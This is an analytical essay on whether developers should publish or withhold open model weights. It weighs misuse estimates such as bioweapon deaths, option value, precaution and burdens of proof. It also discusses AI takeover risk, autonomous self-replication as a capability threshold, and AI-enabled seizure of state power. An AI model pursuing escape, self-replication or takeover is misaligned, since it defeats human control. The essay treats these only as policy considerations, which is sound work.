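*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to check for status quo bias, a related error in which people irrationally prefer an option because it is how things already are. One of its examples is a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent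 chose their existing service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord, writing about technology to raise human intelligence, ask people who think it would make the world worse whether lowering intelligence would make the world better. Most would say no, which implies that the present level happens to be about the best. LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes their reason for doubting this, which is that when something can take a wide range of values, only a few can be better than all the values near them. Anyone who thinks the current value is one of those few should explain why.

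The same test works on a model that is already open, such as GLM-5.2. A person who opposes publishing the next, slightly stronger model can consider whether the world would be better if every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 disappeared tomorrow and people could use it only through a hosted service.

Someone who answers yes is consistent and wants less openness than there is now. But the question makes the harms of withholding easier to see, because removing the model is an act with identifiable victims. Hospitals that run their own copies would have to send patient records to a provider, and Hugging Face could no longer use the model to analyse an attack on its own machines.

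Some of that harm comes from losing a tool that people have built their work around, and they would not suffer it if they had never had the tool. To separate this from the harm of never having the tool, one can also ask whether Z.AI should have published GLM-5.2 at all, knowing what has happened since.

If the answer is no, the person has to say what makes the next model different. One good answer is that it might be the first to match an expert virologist. Another is that defenders might have had time to prepare for GLM-5.2 but not for its successor. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give such a reason. "We have managed with the models we have" is a poor answer, because someone could equally have said it before GLM-5.2 came out.

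Supporters of open release who are glad that GLM-5.2 is open can similarly be asked whether they would publish Claude Mythos 5, with its weaker safeguards. If they would not, they too have a threshold, and they need a reason for putting it above today's open models and below Claude Mythos 5.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test only to judgements about consequences and allow for other moral constraints, so it can't be used to refute someone who objects on principle to doing harm. The test also works better for a quantity that can rise or fall gradually than for a yes-or-no decision about one model.

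In 2026, open models were roughly four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Someone who thinks that a two-month gap would be dangerously short and that a twelve-month gap would leave users too dependent on closed models should be able to explain why the present gap is about right. Nobody chose it, but it might be about as long as defenders need to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Records of how quickly defenders install fixes would show whether that is true.

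## How net assessments count both sides

Listing the harms of withholding next to the harms of release, and weighing the two lists, helps keep the harms of withholding from being overlooked. Researchers and officials have drawn up such lists since 2024, but most have not weighed them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimated that publishing a certain kind of model would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, but still thought the benefits were probably larger.

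### Two assessments from 2024

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, the best-known open models were systems such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. They expected open models to give more people a say in what a model may do, speed up innovation and science, make AI more transparent, and reduce monoculture and market concentration. They qualified most of these benefits. The developer of an open model, for instance, doesn't see how people use the model and so lacks information that helps closed developers improve their products. Publishing weights was also unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

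"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) does not estimate the size of any benefit. It argues that open models reduce monoculture because people can adapt them more easily, so the results should be more varied. Experiments by Rishi Bommasani, one of its authors, had given this argument only mixed support two years earlier.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses misuse systematically, using six steps. It checks seven studies against those steps and finds six of them incomplete, which does not show that the risks were small. It then applies the steps to two kinds of misuse. It concludes that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images easy to produce and good defences were hard to find. For finding software flaws, it concludes that the added risk was low, partly because it assumes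 that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. In 2026, that assumption held mainly for the defenders to whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give access, and their lead lasted only months.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it does not cover what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. It therefore helps to estimate $T$ in the net-effect formula, but not $C$ or $F$. The framework also omits AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power.

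The US government published its own assessment that July. President Biden had ordered a study of whether to restrict open weights, and the job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

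- It is larger with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is larger than with other technology, including smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already public.

NTIA was right to apply the same conditions to benefits as to risks. If a start-up can already do a job with Llama 2, a new open model brings it no marginal benefit for that job.

The available evidence did not fit these conditions well. The president's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but some of the clearest harm came from much smaller ones. People were using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters, to make sexual images of children. Evidence that a future model is dangerous might also arrive only after its developer has published the model. NTIA could not say whether open models' marginal risks exceeded their benefits, overall or within a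 single area such as cybersecurity. It advised the government not to restrict them yet, but to collect evidence and be ready to act. It wanted officials to track, among other things, the lag between closed and open models. Two years later, AISI published a measurement of that lag for hacking.

In its executive summary, NTIA says that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". In the body of the report, it more cautiously expects open weights to make the market for products built on AI more competitive, but not to have much effect on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also warned that open models could make the market seem more competitive than it is. Someone who read only the summary would probably set $C$ too high.

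### The International AI Safety Report

The most widely supported assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the expert review. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

The section on open models covers the risks of misuse, of being unable to recall a model, and of products inheriting flaws from the model underneath. It also covers the benefits for research, privacy and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Outsiders are more likely to find a model's flaws if they have its weights, according to the section, though nothing guarantees that they will. The section does not discuss market concentration or dependence on a few providers, perhaps because this edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.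 Unfamiliarity with these issues is an unlikely reason, because Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. The difficult decisions concern models that are both dangerous and useful. In the same section, they describe assessing marginal risk as one possible approach and call it complex in practice, but they do not explain how to weigh the result against the benefits.

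The section includes theft of model weights. Thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and they would not have a company's legal or commercial reasons to be careful. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Every theft that would happen despite withholding reduces $T$, because withholding does not prevent the misuse that follows.

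In the other direction, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that managing the risks of open models also protects their benefits by avoiding a backlash. If one reckless release led governments to ban open models generally, hospitals would lose access to harmless ones too. Withholding the reckless model would then have an ancillary benefit, which belongs in $A$.

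The table compares the assessments. The column for Bengio and colleagues covers only their section on open models.

| | Kapoor and colleagues | NTIA | Bengio and colleagues | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated power** | Argument only | Argument, plus figures on who owns chips | No mention | Brief argument that public awareness may help prevent a coup |
| **Dependence on a few providers** | Argument about researchers, who lose models that developers retire | Argument about start-ups, which incumbents may cut off | No mention | No mention |
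| **Shared failures** | Argument only | Argument, including the danger of one dominant open model | Only flaws inherited from open models | No mention |
| **Weaker outside scrutiny** | Argument, plus an index of developers' transparency | Argument only | Argument only | Argument about safety research, a main benefit in his estimate |
| **Misuse** | Review of seven studies | Review by type of harm | Review of the evidence | About 100,000 deaths a year |
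| **Verdict** | Too little evidence | No restrictions yet | No overall verdict | Benefits probably larger, up to a certain level of capability |

None of these assessments measures how much a release would reduce any of the four countervailing risks. NTIA's chip figures show that computing power is concentrated, but not what would change if a developer published a model.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

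Greenblatt was responding to Anthropic's 2025 warning about Claude Opus 4, which mainly concerned help for amateurs making biological weapons. He asked whether it would be bad if open models could give such help.

His baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of help. Compared with that, he thought open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. He put Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million. Multiplying the two gives

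$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

deaths a year, which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 percent a year. If it is only 0.1 percent, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

That average could be reasonable, because Greenblatt expects pandemic deaths to be heavy-tailed. If nine out of ten such pandemics killed 10 million people and the tenth killed 910 million, the average would be 100 million. But 91 percent of the expected deaths would come from a kind of event with no recent precedent. Greenblatt also suggests that one well-publicised attack could inspire others. He does not show how he combined these considerations and calls the total quite uncertain, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

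Righetti (2025) made a more detailed estimate for GovAI, a research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without new protective measures, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI also helped people find new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000.

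The gap between an increase of 12,000 and Greenblatt's 100,000 may be smaller than it seems. Righetti's 90 percent range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the 14,000 appears to be the median. Adding up expected deaths requires the mean, which is much higher than the median when a distribution has a long upper tail. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, and the increase is nearer 50,000 a year.

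The two estimates reach these totals differently. Righetti expects many more epidemics than Greenblatt does, but with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Better evidence on either the number of epidemics or the deaths per epidemic could move the estimates further apart.

Neither Righetti's estimate nor a larger survey isolates the effect of open weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts forecast the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, had already done so by April 2025.

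### What would have to outweigh them

Greenblatt first considered the ordinary benefits of release. At \$1 million to \$10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. To offset that loss, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than offering the same model as a service. He doubted that it would, so on these grounds alone he would have called release harmful.

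The net assessment changed when he included the risk of AI takeover. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30 percent and thought open models could reduce it in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies could retrain a capable model, remove its refusals and study its internals. More people would also see what AI can do and take its dangers seriously.

He gives no figure for this reduction, but the size needed to break even is easy to work out. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which release lowers the chance of a takeover that kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the lives saved exceed 100,000 when

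$$\Delta > \frac{100{,}000}{8{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000012$$

or about 0.0012 percentage points. If the chance of takeover is 30 percent, release would have to bring it down to 29.9988 percent.

This break-even point depends on several assumptions. Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths are per year, while a lower chance of takeover is a one-time gain. If the models caused that many deaths every year for ten years, the required reduction would be 0.012 percentage points. The required reduction would also be larger if a takeover left some people alive, and smaller for anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

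All of these thresholds are tiny, so the verdict turns on $\Delta$, which nobody has measured:

| Change in the chance of takeover | Expected lives saved or lost through takeover | Net result after 100,000 other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls by 0.01 points** | 820,000 saved | 720,000 saved |
| **Falls by 0.001 points** | 82,000 saved | 18,000 lost |
| **No change** | 0 | 100,000 lost |
| **Rises by 0.01 points** | 820,000 lost | 920,000 lost |

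No experiment could detect a change this small. An analyst can estimate it in steps, but each step requires another guess. Suppose that better safety research could remove a tenth of the 30 percent risk, that outside researchers with open models would contribute a twentieth of that improvement, and that 1 percent of their contribution depends on having models this capable. The reduction is then 0.0015 percentage points, or 123,000 expected lives, which is just enough to offset the expected deaths from release. If any one of those guesses is double the true value, release causes more expected deaths than it prevents.

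The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Greenblatt notes that open models also help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the chance of takeover by 0.001 percentage points, it would cancel 82,000 of the 123,000 lives in the example. He also speculates that open models could have the opposite effect, slowing the largest AI companies by taking revenue from them.

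Estimating the deaths more precisely would not help much. Whether the true figure is 10,000 or a million a year, the break-even point is still a small fraction of a percentage point. The same arithmetic could justify almost any harmful policy that someone believed would reduce the chance of takeover very slightly, which is a good reason to use it cautiously, as Greenblatt did. He called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declined to campaign for it, but he also advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against it.

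He thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. An impartial body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, would have a better claim to decide. He also wanted developers to press for better screening of DNA orders and to filter virology data out of the training material. He guessed that this filtering might cut the added risk to a half or a third. The case for release would weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step in that direction in 2026 by admitting a few evaluators.

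### Where he would oppose release

Greenblatt expected the balance to change as models improved. In 2025, he thought publishing a model's weights would probably be bad if the model could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- replicate and adapt autonomously, meaning that it could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without human help
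- significantly speed up research on biological weapons, though he was less certain about this than about AI research

He would also object if the release revealed important technical advances that other leading developers did not yet know about. He might accept even very capable open models if researchers had largely solved the problem of controlling AI, depending on the danger from biological weapons at the time.

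The threshold for AI research may now be close. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That estimate measures the models' abilities, while Greenblatt's 1.5 measures algorithms alone, so the two figures are not equivalent. Open models trail closed ones by months, so a developer could soon face this decision with an open model.

Greenblatt thought large companies or governments were somewhat unlikely to want to publish models this capable. He was therefore unsure whether campaigning against such releases would be useful, even though he expected them to do harm.

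### Counting one harm three times

An analyst who tries to include every countervailing risk can easily count some of them more than once. If one company supplies the model that 100 hospitals use, the company has market power, the hospitals depend on it, and its failures affect all of them at once. NTIA observes that monoculture can result from market concentration. An analyst who scores concentration, dependence and monoculture separately may therefore count the same outage three times.

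In the earlier invented example, withholding comes out ahead by 7 after 9 units of countervailing risk are subtracted. Suppose those 9 units are 4 from outages, 3 from the company's political influence and 2 from flaws that outsiders would have found. If the analyst counts the outages three times, countervailing risk rises to 17 and withholding falls behind by 1, so the counting error alone reverses the advice.

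To avoid counting the same harm twice, the analyst can list events instead of causes and enter each event once. An outage at all 100 hospitals at once may do more harm than 100 separate outages, in which case the analyst should raise its score rather than enter it twice. The causes still matter for choosing a remedy, such as a second supplier or a downloaded copy.

Misuse can also be double-counted. NTIA discusses political deepfakes and disinformation under separate headings, and the fake 2022 video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to lay down their arms fits both. NTIA doesn't add up the risks it lists, so the overlap causes no error there, but it would inflate $T$ for anyone who did.

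### Comparing a real policy with an ideal one

Greenblatt's baseline assumes that closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But he notes that companies had deployed o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 without such safeguards, although these models beat expert virologists on a test. He thought it quite plausible, perhaps 35 percent likely, that o3 could substantially help someone who knew how to get the best out of it. If a terrorist can get that help from a closed model, keeping another model's weights private prevents fewer deaths. If closed models already allowed 40 percent of the attacks that open ones would, the number of deaths prevented would fall from 100,000 to 60,000.

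Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, and asked analysts to examine how well a hosted service's safeguards work. The opposite mistake is to treat one company's bad safeguards as permission for another to release its model's weights. NTIA rejected the idea that distributing an unsafe open model is wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

Crediting withholding with the effects of other policies is equally misleading. In one scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, and the median expert puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 percent. That estimate falls to 0.4 percent if governments require frontier models to be closed, companies add protections against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The survey summary does not separate the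 effect of closed weights. Screening would stop some attackers even if every model were open, so withholding cannot account for the whole 0.85-percentage-point drop.

Supporters of release can make the same mistake by imagining a world in which every clinic can run its own copy of an open model, thousands of experts look for flaws and everyone installs the repairs. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that published weights make some kinds of scrutiny possible but do not ensure that it happens. NTIA added that the benefits depend on whether people also have computing power, training data and skilled staff.

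In the invented example, misuse causes 80 units of harm under withholding because real safeguards sometimes fail. An analyst who assumes safeguards work much better might enter 70, which raises withholding's advantage from 7 to 17. Another who assumes open release would work perfectly might put countervailing risk at 15 instead of 9, which cuts the advantage to 1. An analyst who makes both mistakes gets 11, which is close to the correct figure of 7 only because the errors partly cancel. A fair comparison would use the rate at which attackers get past real safeguards and the number of hospitals that actually run their own models.

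## Whether withholding is a safe default

Nobody can be sure whether releasing a model's weights or withholding them carries the larger risks. A developer must still choose, and many people think it should keep the weights private until there is a good reason to publish them. The best argument for this default is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can never recall published ones, so while it is unsure, it should choose the option it can reverse. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and their work supports waiting only under certain conditions.

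### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the idea to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) gives the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, where a landowner decides whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent. The owner will later learn whether the land is worth more developed or wild, but can use that knowledge only if the land is still undeveloped.

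Analysts miss this advantage if they replace uncertain future outcomes with their average and decide everything at the start. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, did this.

The same reasoning fits model weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit $b$ in each of two periods. There is a probability $q$ that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at any time does harm $H$. If the developer waits for one period, it finds out whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it is harmless. Waiting costs $c$ in countervailing risk, such as outages at hospitals that depend on a hosted model. The expected results are

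$$\text{publish now: } 2b-qH\qquad\text{wait: } (1-q)b-c$$

so waiting is better when

$$qH>b(1+q)+c$$

Take $b=10$, $q=0.05$ and $H=300$, which are invented figures:

| | Waiting costs nothing ($c=0$) | Waiting costs 5 ($c=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | 5 | 5 |
| **Wait one period** | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The model is equally dangerous in both columns, but the advice changes once $c$ is above 4.5. An analyst who assumes that waiting has no downside will therefore recommend waiting too often.

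### What the developer learns by waiting

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains that uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough to create this kind of option value. There must also be an opportunity to learn. Fisher's formula makes the reason clear. If $P$ is the second-period value of publishing and $W$ the second-period value of withholding, the option value is

$$E[\max(P,W)]-\max(E[P],E[W])$$

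where $E$ stands for the expected value. The left-hand term is what the developer can expect if it chooses after learning the truth, and the right-hand term is what it can expect if it has to choose without learning anything. In the example, $W$ is 0, and $P$ is 10 for a harmless model and −290 for a dangerous one. A developer that learns the truth can expect 9.5. One that learns nothing does best by never publishing, which is worth 0, so the option value is 9.5.

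If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, it should publish at once, because publishing has an expected value of 5 and withholding has a value of 0. Release is still irreversible, but irreversibility alone does not justify waiting. If $H$ were above 400, the developer should withhold even if it could learn nothing, because the expected harm would exceed the total benefit from both periods.

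Real tests give incomplete information. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a dangerous model. With the same figures, and if the delay itself causes no loss, waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 69 percent of dangerous models. If the delay causes a loss of 2, the test must catch at least 83 percent. Krueger's warning that tests can reveal danger but not prove safety is usually an argument for caution, but it also weakens the case for a temporary delay, because a developer that cannot trust a good result has little reason to wait for one.

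How much a developer learns while it waits also depends on what it does in that time. The owner of Fisher's land learns its value simply as time passes, but a developer that locks a model away learns much less than one that hosts it, tests it and watches how people try to abuse it. Some things may become clear only after the weights are released, such as whether thousands of outside researchers would find more flaws than a few invited evaluators. The case for withholding by default is therefore stronger if the developer first decides what it needs to find out and how.

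### When somebody else publishes first

The example also assumes that a dangerous model stays private if its developer decides not to publish it, but another company may publish an equally dangerous one. If the chance of this happening by the start of the second period is more than 31 percent, waiting is worse than publishing immediately, even when $c$ is zero. When it does happen, the developer has given up a period of benefits without preventing the harm.

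The delay may still help if defenders use it. Suppose another company is certain to publish an equivalent model in the second period. Assuming waiting has no drawbacks, it beats immediate release only if defenders can cut the harm from 300 units to less than 100. That might be possible for flaws in a web browser, but it would be very hard for a new pathogen.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the delay does not affect everyone equally. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities through distillation or use a foreign one. A volunteer who maintains a hospital's software often has none of those routes. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting an adequate substitute at any moment. If it gets one at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year, the probability that it still has none after $t$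 years is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute for the withheld model, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, an attacker has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. If both can use the model equally well, releasing it then adds more to the defender's expected abilities than to the attacker's.

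The result can easily go the other way. If attackers would take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders eight months, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attacker as to the defender after a year. Less capable criminals also gain nearly the model's full value from release, because they have almost no other way to get it. Commey therefore treats faster substitution by attackers as only one consideration in favor of publishing, which a wave of small-scale misuse could outweigh.

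An analyst can estimate some of these times. AISI estimates a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability, which suggests that in 2026 both attackers and defenders could expect a substitute sooner than Commey assumed.

### Whether concentrated power can be undone

Those who argue for waiting treat release as permanent and withholding as temporary. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way, then distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. Economists usually mean that a decision removes choices people would like to have later. Environmental ethicists may mean that it destroys something distinctive that ordinary benefits cannot make up for.

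Publishing weights is irreversible in the economists' sense, but the danger may fade even though the copies remain. A model that can break into today's browsers becomes less useful to criminals as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. Deaths in an attack are still permanent, though, and a model that can help design a pathogen may stay dangerous for many years.

Some losses from withholding are permanent too. If a biologist has to wait two years for a model that would have helped her find a treatment, she can still do the research later, but it won't help patients who died in the meantime.

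A company's power over its customers is usually easier to undo. Anthropic's exclusive hold on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview lasted less than five months. As long as rivals keep catching up and customers can switch, this concentration of power looks more like a temporary harm than a permanent one.

A concentration of political power could be reversible for years and then become permanent quite suddenly. Officials can investigate a company that is gaining too much influence, and voters can elect a government that will restrain it. But if a small group replaced soldiers and officials with AI that only it could use, as Davidson and colleagues fear, there might be nobody left who could make it publish the weights or give up power. This forecast is about AI that can do most of the work of running a state, so it gives little reason to publish a model that is slightly better at writing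 code.

Even a small chance of permanent loss from withholding can tip the decision toward publishing. Suppose waiting causes 2 units of harm through outages and lost scrutiny, and also brings a 1 percent chance of a lasting harm as large as the one from a dangerous release. That chance adds 3 units of expected harm, which raises $c$ to 5 and makes publishing the better choice. An analyst may count the 1 percent only if publishing this particular model would have removed it.

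Economists face the same problem with pollution. Some pollutants stay in the environment for a very long time, but a factory cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to control them. When acting and waiting are both partly irreversible, no simple rule favours delay.

In Commey's model, withholding looks better if it is assumed to cause no lasting losses. The basic version makes this assumption, but it includes a permanent loss from publishing weights. Commey then varied 13 assumptions across 2,048 combinations, including possible lasting losses under controlled access from political capture, a breach at the provider or a failure that hits many users at once. Permanent control was the best of four policies in 25.8 percent of cases when those losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7 percent when they were in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities,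 since they depend on the ranges chosen. The overall share for permanent control varied from 7.7 to 32.3 percent when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges for all the assumptions.

The developer must also be willing to publish the weights if it finds that the model is harmless. If the model makes money as a hosted service, its managers may keep finding reasons to wait. In the original example, waiting is worth 9.5 only if the developer is certain to publish a model that proves harmless. If the chance that it would publish such a model is below about 53 percent, immediate release is better even when the delay itself causes no loss. A developer can make its promise to publish more believable by announcing in advance which results would lead it to do so and letting an outside body decide whether the actual results qualify.

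### Precaution in every direction

Some people would justify withholding by the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry". Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A stronger form, in the Wingspread Declaration that a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

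Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that regulators should sometimes act against small or uncertain risks, but he objects to the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". If every option creates some risk to health or the environment, a rule against creating risks forbids them all, including doing nothing.

A rule against any option that might cause harm would forbid publishing model weights, because a criminal might use the model against a hospital. It would also forbid withholding them, because the hospital might then depend on a single provider or miss a flaw that outsiders would have found. It would even forbid hosting the model for vetted users, since they could misuse it and everyone else would still depend on the developer.

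Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They focus more on losses than on forgone gains, and more on dangers that come easily to mind. Heat waves, for instance, get little public attention compared with plane crashes. People may also consider a regulation's direct effect but not its effects on the rest of the system. Interest groups can exploit this. Sunstein's example is European farmers who invoke precaution to hold back American competitors that use genetically modified crops. A company that sells a closed model could likewise invoke precaution against open models, though its warning might still be correct.

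One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Most decisions about weights would then fall outside the principle, and people could make them by comparing harms and benefits. The principle would not rule out publishing a small model that might help fraudsters write better emails, but it would count heavily against releasing a model that might help an amateur start a pandemic, even if the probability were low and uncertain.

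This reply to Sunstein works well when only one option carries a plausible risk of catastrophe. Keeping one virology model private is unlikely to give anyone control of a state, so the limited principle favours withholding it. The reply works less well for a general model that could both help terrorists and give its owner overwhelming power. Releasing and withholding may then each risk catastrophe, and precaution cannot settle the choice without some estimate of how likely each catastrophe is and how much the decision would change that likelihood.

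### Who has to prove what

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong precautionary principle as a rule about evidence. When an activity poses a serious threat, regulation applies by default, and anyone who wants to carry out the activity must show why regulation should not apply. American law already treats new medicines this way, requiring a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a drug. The country still makes decisions about drugs, so the principle need not cause paralysis.

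Sachs compares this with the American chemicals law of the time, under which the government had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Manufacturers had little reason to investigate their own products, so basic toxicity information did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in goods such as cookware and toys. A developer likewise knows more about its model than a regulator does, and will have a stronger reason to share that knowledge if it needs permission to publish.

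Sachs suggests that the law could require the proponent of an activity to show that its benefits outweigh its costs, rather than prove that it is completely safe. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would then have a reason to collect evidence about outages, lost research and dependence, which existing assessments mostly lack. But a company that preferred to keep its weights private would not have to justify doing so. Sunstein's objection therefore still partly applies, because somebody has to decide which choice needs a justification.

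Brooks would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The law would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. He would also consider how confident people are in their estimates, so a speculative forecast of enormous harm would not be enough to justify a restriction. This protects developers from rules based on guesswork, but people may be unable to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe with confidence until it happens.

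Özcan and colleagues would make withholding the default, with developers opening advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. A government that waited for clear harm might act too late.

In practice the two rules overlap a good deal. Brooks accepts independent tests before release and wants developers to document why they decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues expect most models to remain open. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

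Suppose 100 models get inconclusive results and five of them are dangerous. With the earlier figures, each model would bring 20 units of benefit over two periods and each dangerous one would do 300 units of harm.

| | Permission by default | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | Developers may publish all 100 models | All 100 models stay private |
| **Cost of error** | 1,400 units: 1,500 of harm from the five dangerous models, less 100 of benefit | 1,900 units of benefit lost from the 95 harmless models, plus any countervailing risk |
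| **Who bears most of it** | Victims of misuse, many of whom never used the models | People who would have used the models or gained from research on them, and customers who depend on closed providers |

Permission by default results in less harm here. If each dangerous model did 400 units of harm, the two rules would result in equal harm before counting countervailing risk. Above that, the safety-first rule would result in less harm unless the countervailing risk were large. This is a reason to set different burdens of proof for different dangers. Critics might have to prove that a model's help with ordinary fraud is unacceptable, while a developer might have to show that its model would not help an amateur make a pandemic virus.

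Whether the default is to release or withhold, most of the harm from a mistake falls on people other than the developer. A company that publishes a dangerous model can lose money and reputation, but victims of an attack that uses the model can lose much more. If the company withholds a harmless model instead, it may profit because customers have to pay for access.

The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in Anthropic's July post would still involve a default. The weights would stay private until the test was over, and the regulator would need a rule for unclear results.

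### A company's habit and a country's law

A company that withholds its model's weights by default controls only its own model. If it is too cautious, another company can release a similar model and limit the harm from withholding. The first company can also reverse its decision without legislation. These are good reasons to let developers be more cautious than the law requires.

One company's caution fails for the same reason. Özcan and colleagues observe that one developer may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its own is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

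$$1-0.8^5\approx67\%$$

A company's default may also suit its business better than it suits the public. In Commey's model, a private developer weighs its profit against only the harm it has to pay for. Depending on how it makes money, it may wrongly release or withhold weights.

A law can correct both problems, but its mistakes are harder to work around or reverse. If it wrongly requires every developer in a country to withhold, no domestic rival can release an open model instead. Hospitals become more dependent on the remaining providers, and legislators may take years to change the rule. According to Brooks, American legislators have proposed licensing systems that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models without permission. A legal default that strict needs much better evidence than one company's decision to wait six months does.

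An American law requiring developers to withhold weights would also achieve little while Chinese developers kept publishing capable models. China might eventually adopt a similar default. Observers have predicted since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that Beijing would force its companies to keep their models private, yet the open releases have continued. Webster notes that China's rules on generative AI give equal emphasis to development and security, and he thinks the government has not decided how to balance them for open models. If China and the United States both required developers to withhold a model that could help start a pandemic, the rule would prevent far more misuse than either country's law could alone. Only a few companies and the two governments would then have the model, so the countries would need some way to check how each of them used it.

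The US Constitution may limit how far the law can restrict the release of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. American courts presume that it is unconstitutional for the government to block speech before it is published. If they treated weights as speech, the government would have to justify stopping a release, even if Congress had put the burden of proof on the developer. The First Amendment would not require a company to justify keeping its own weights private.
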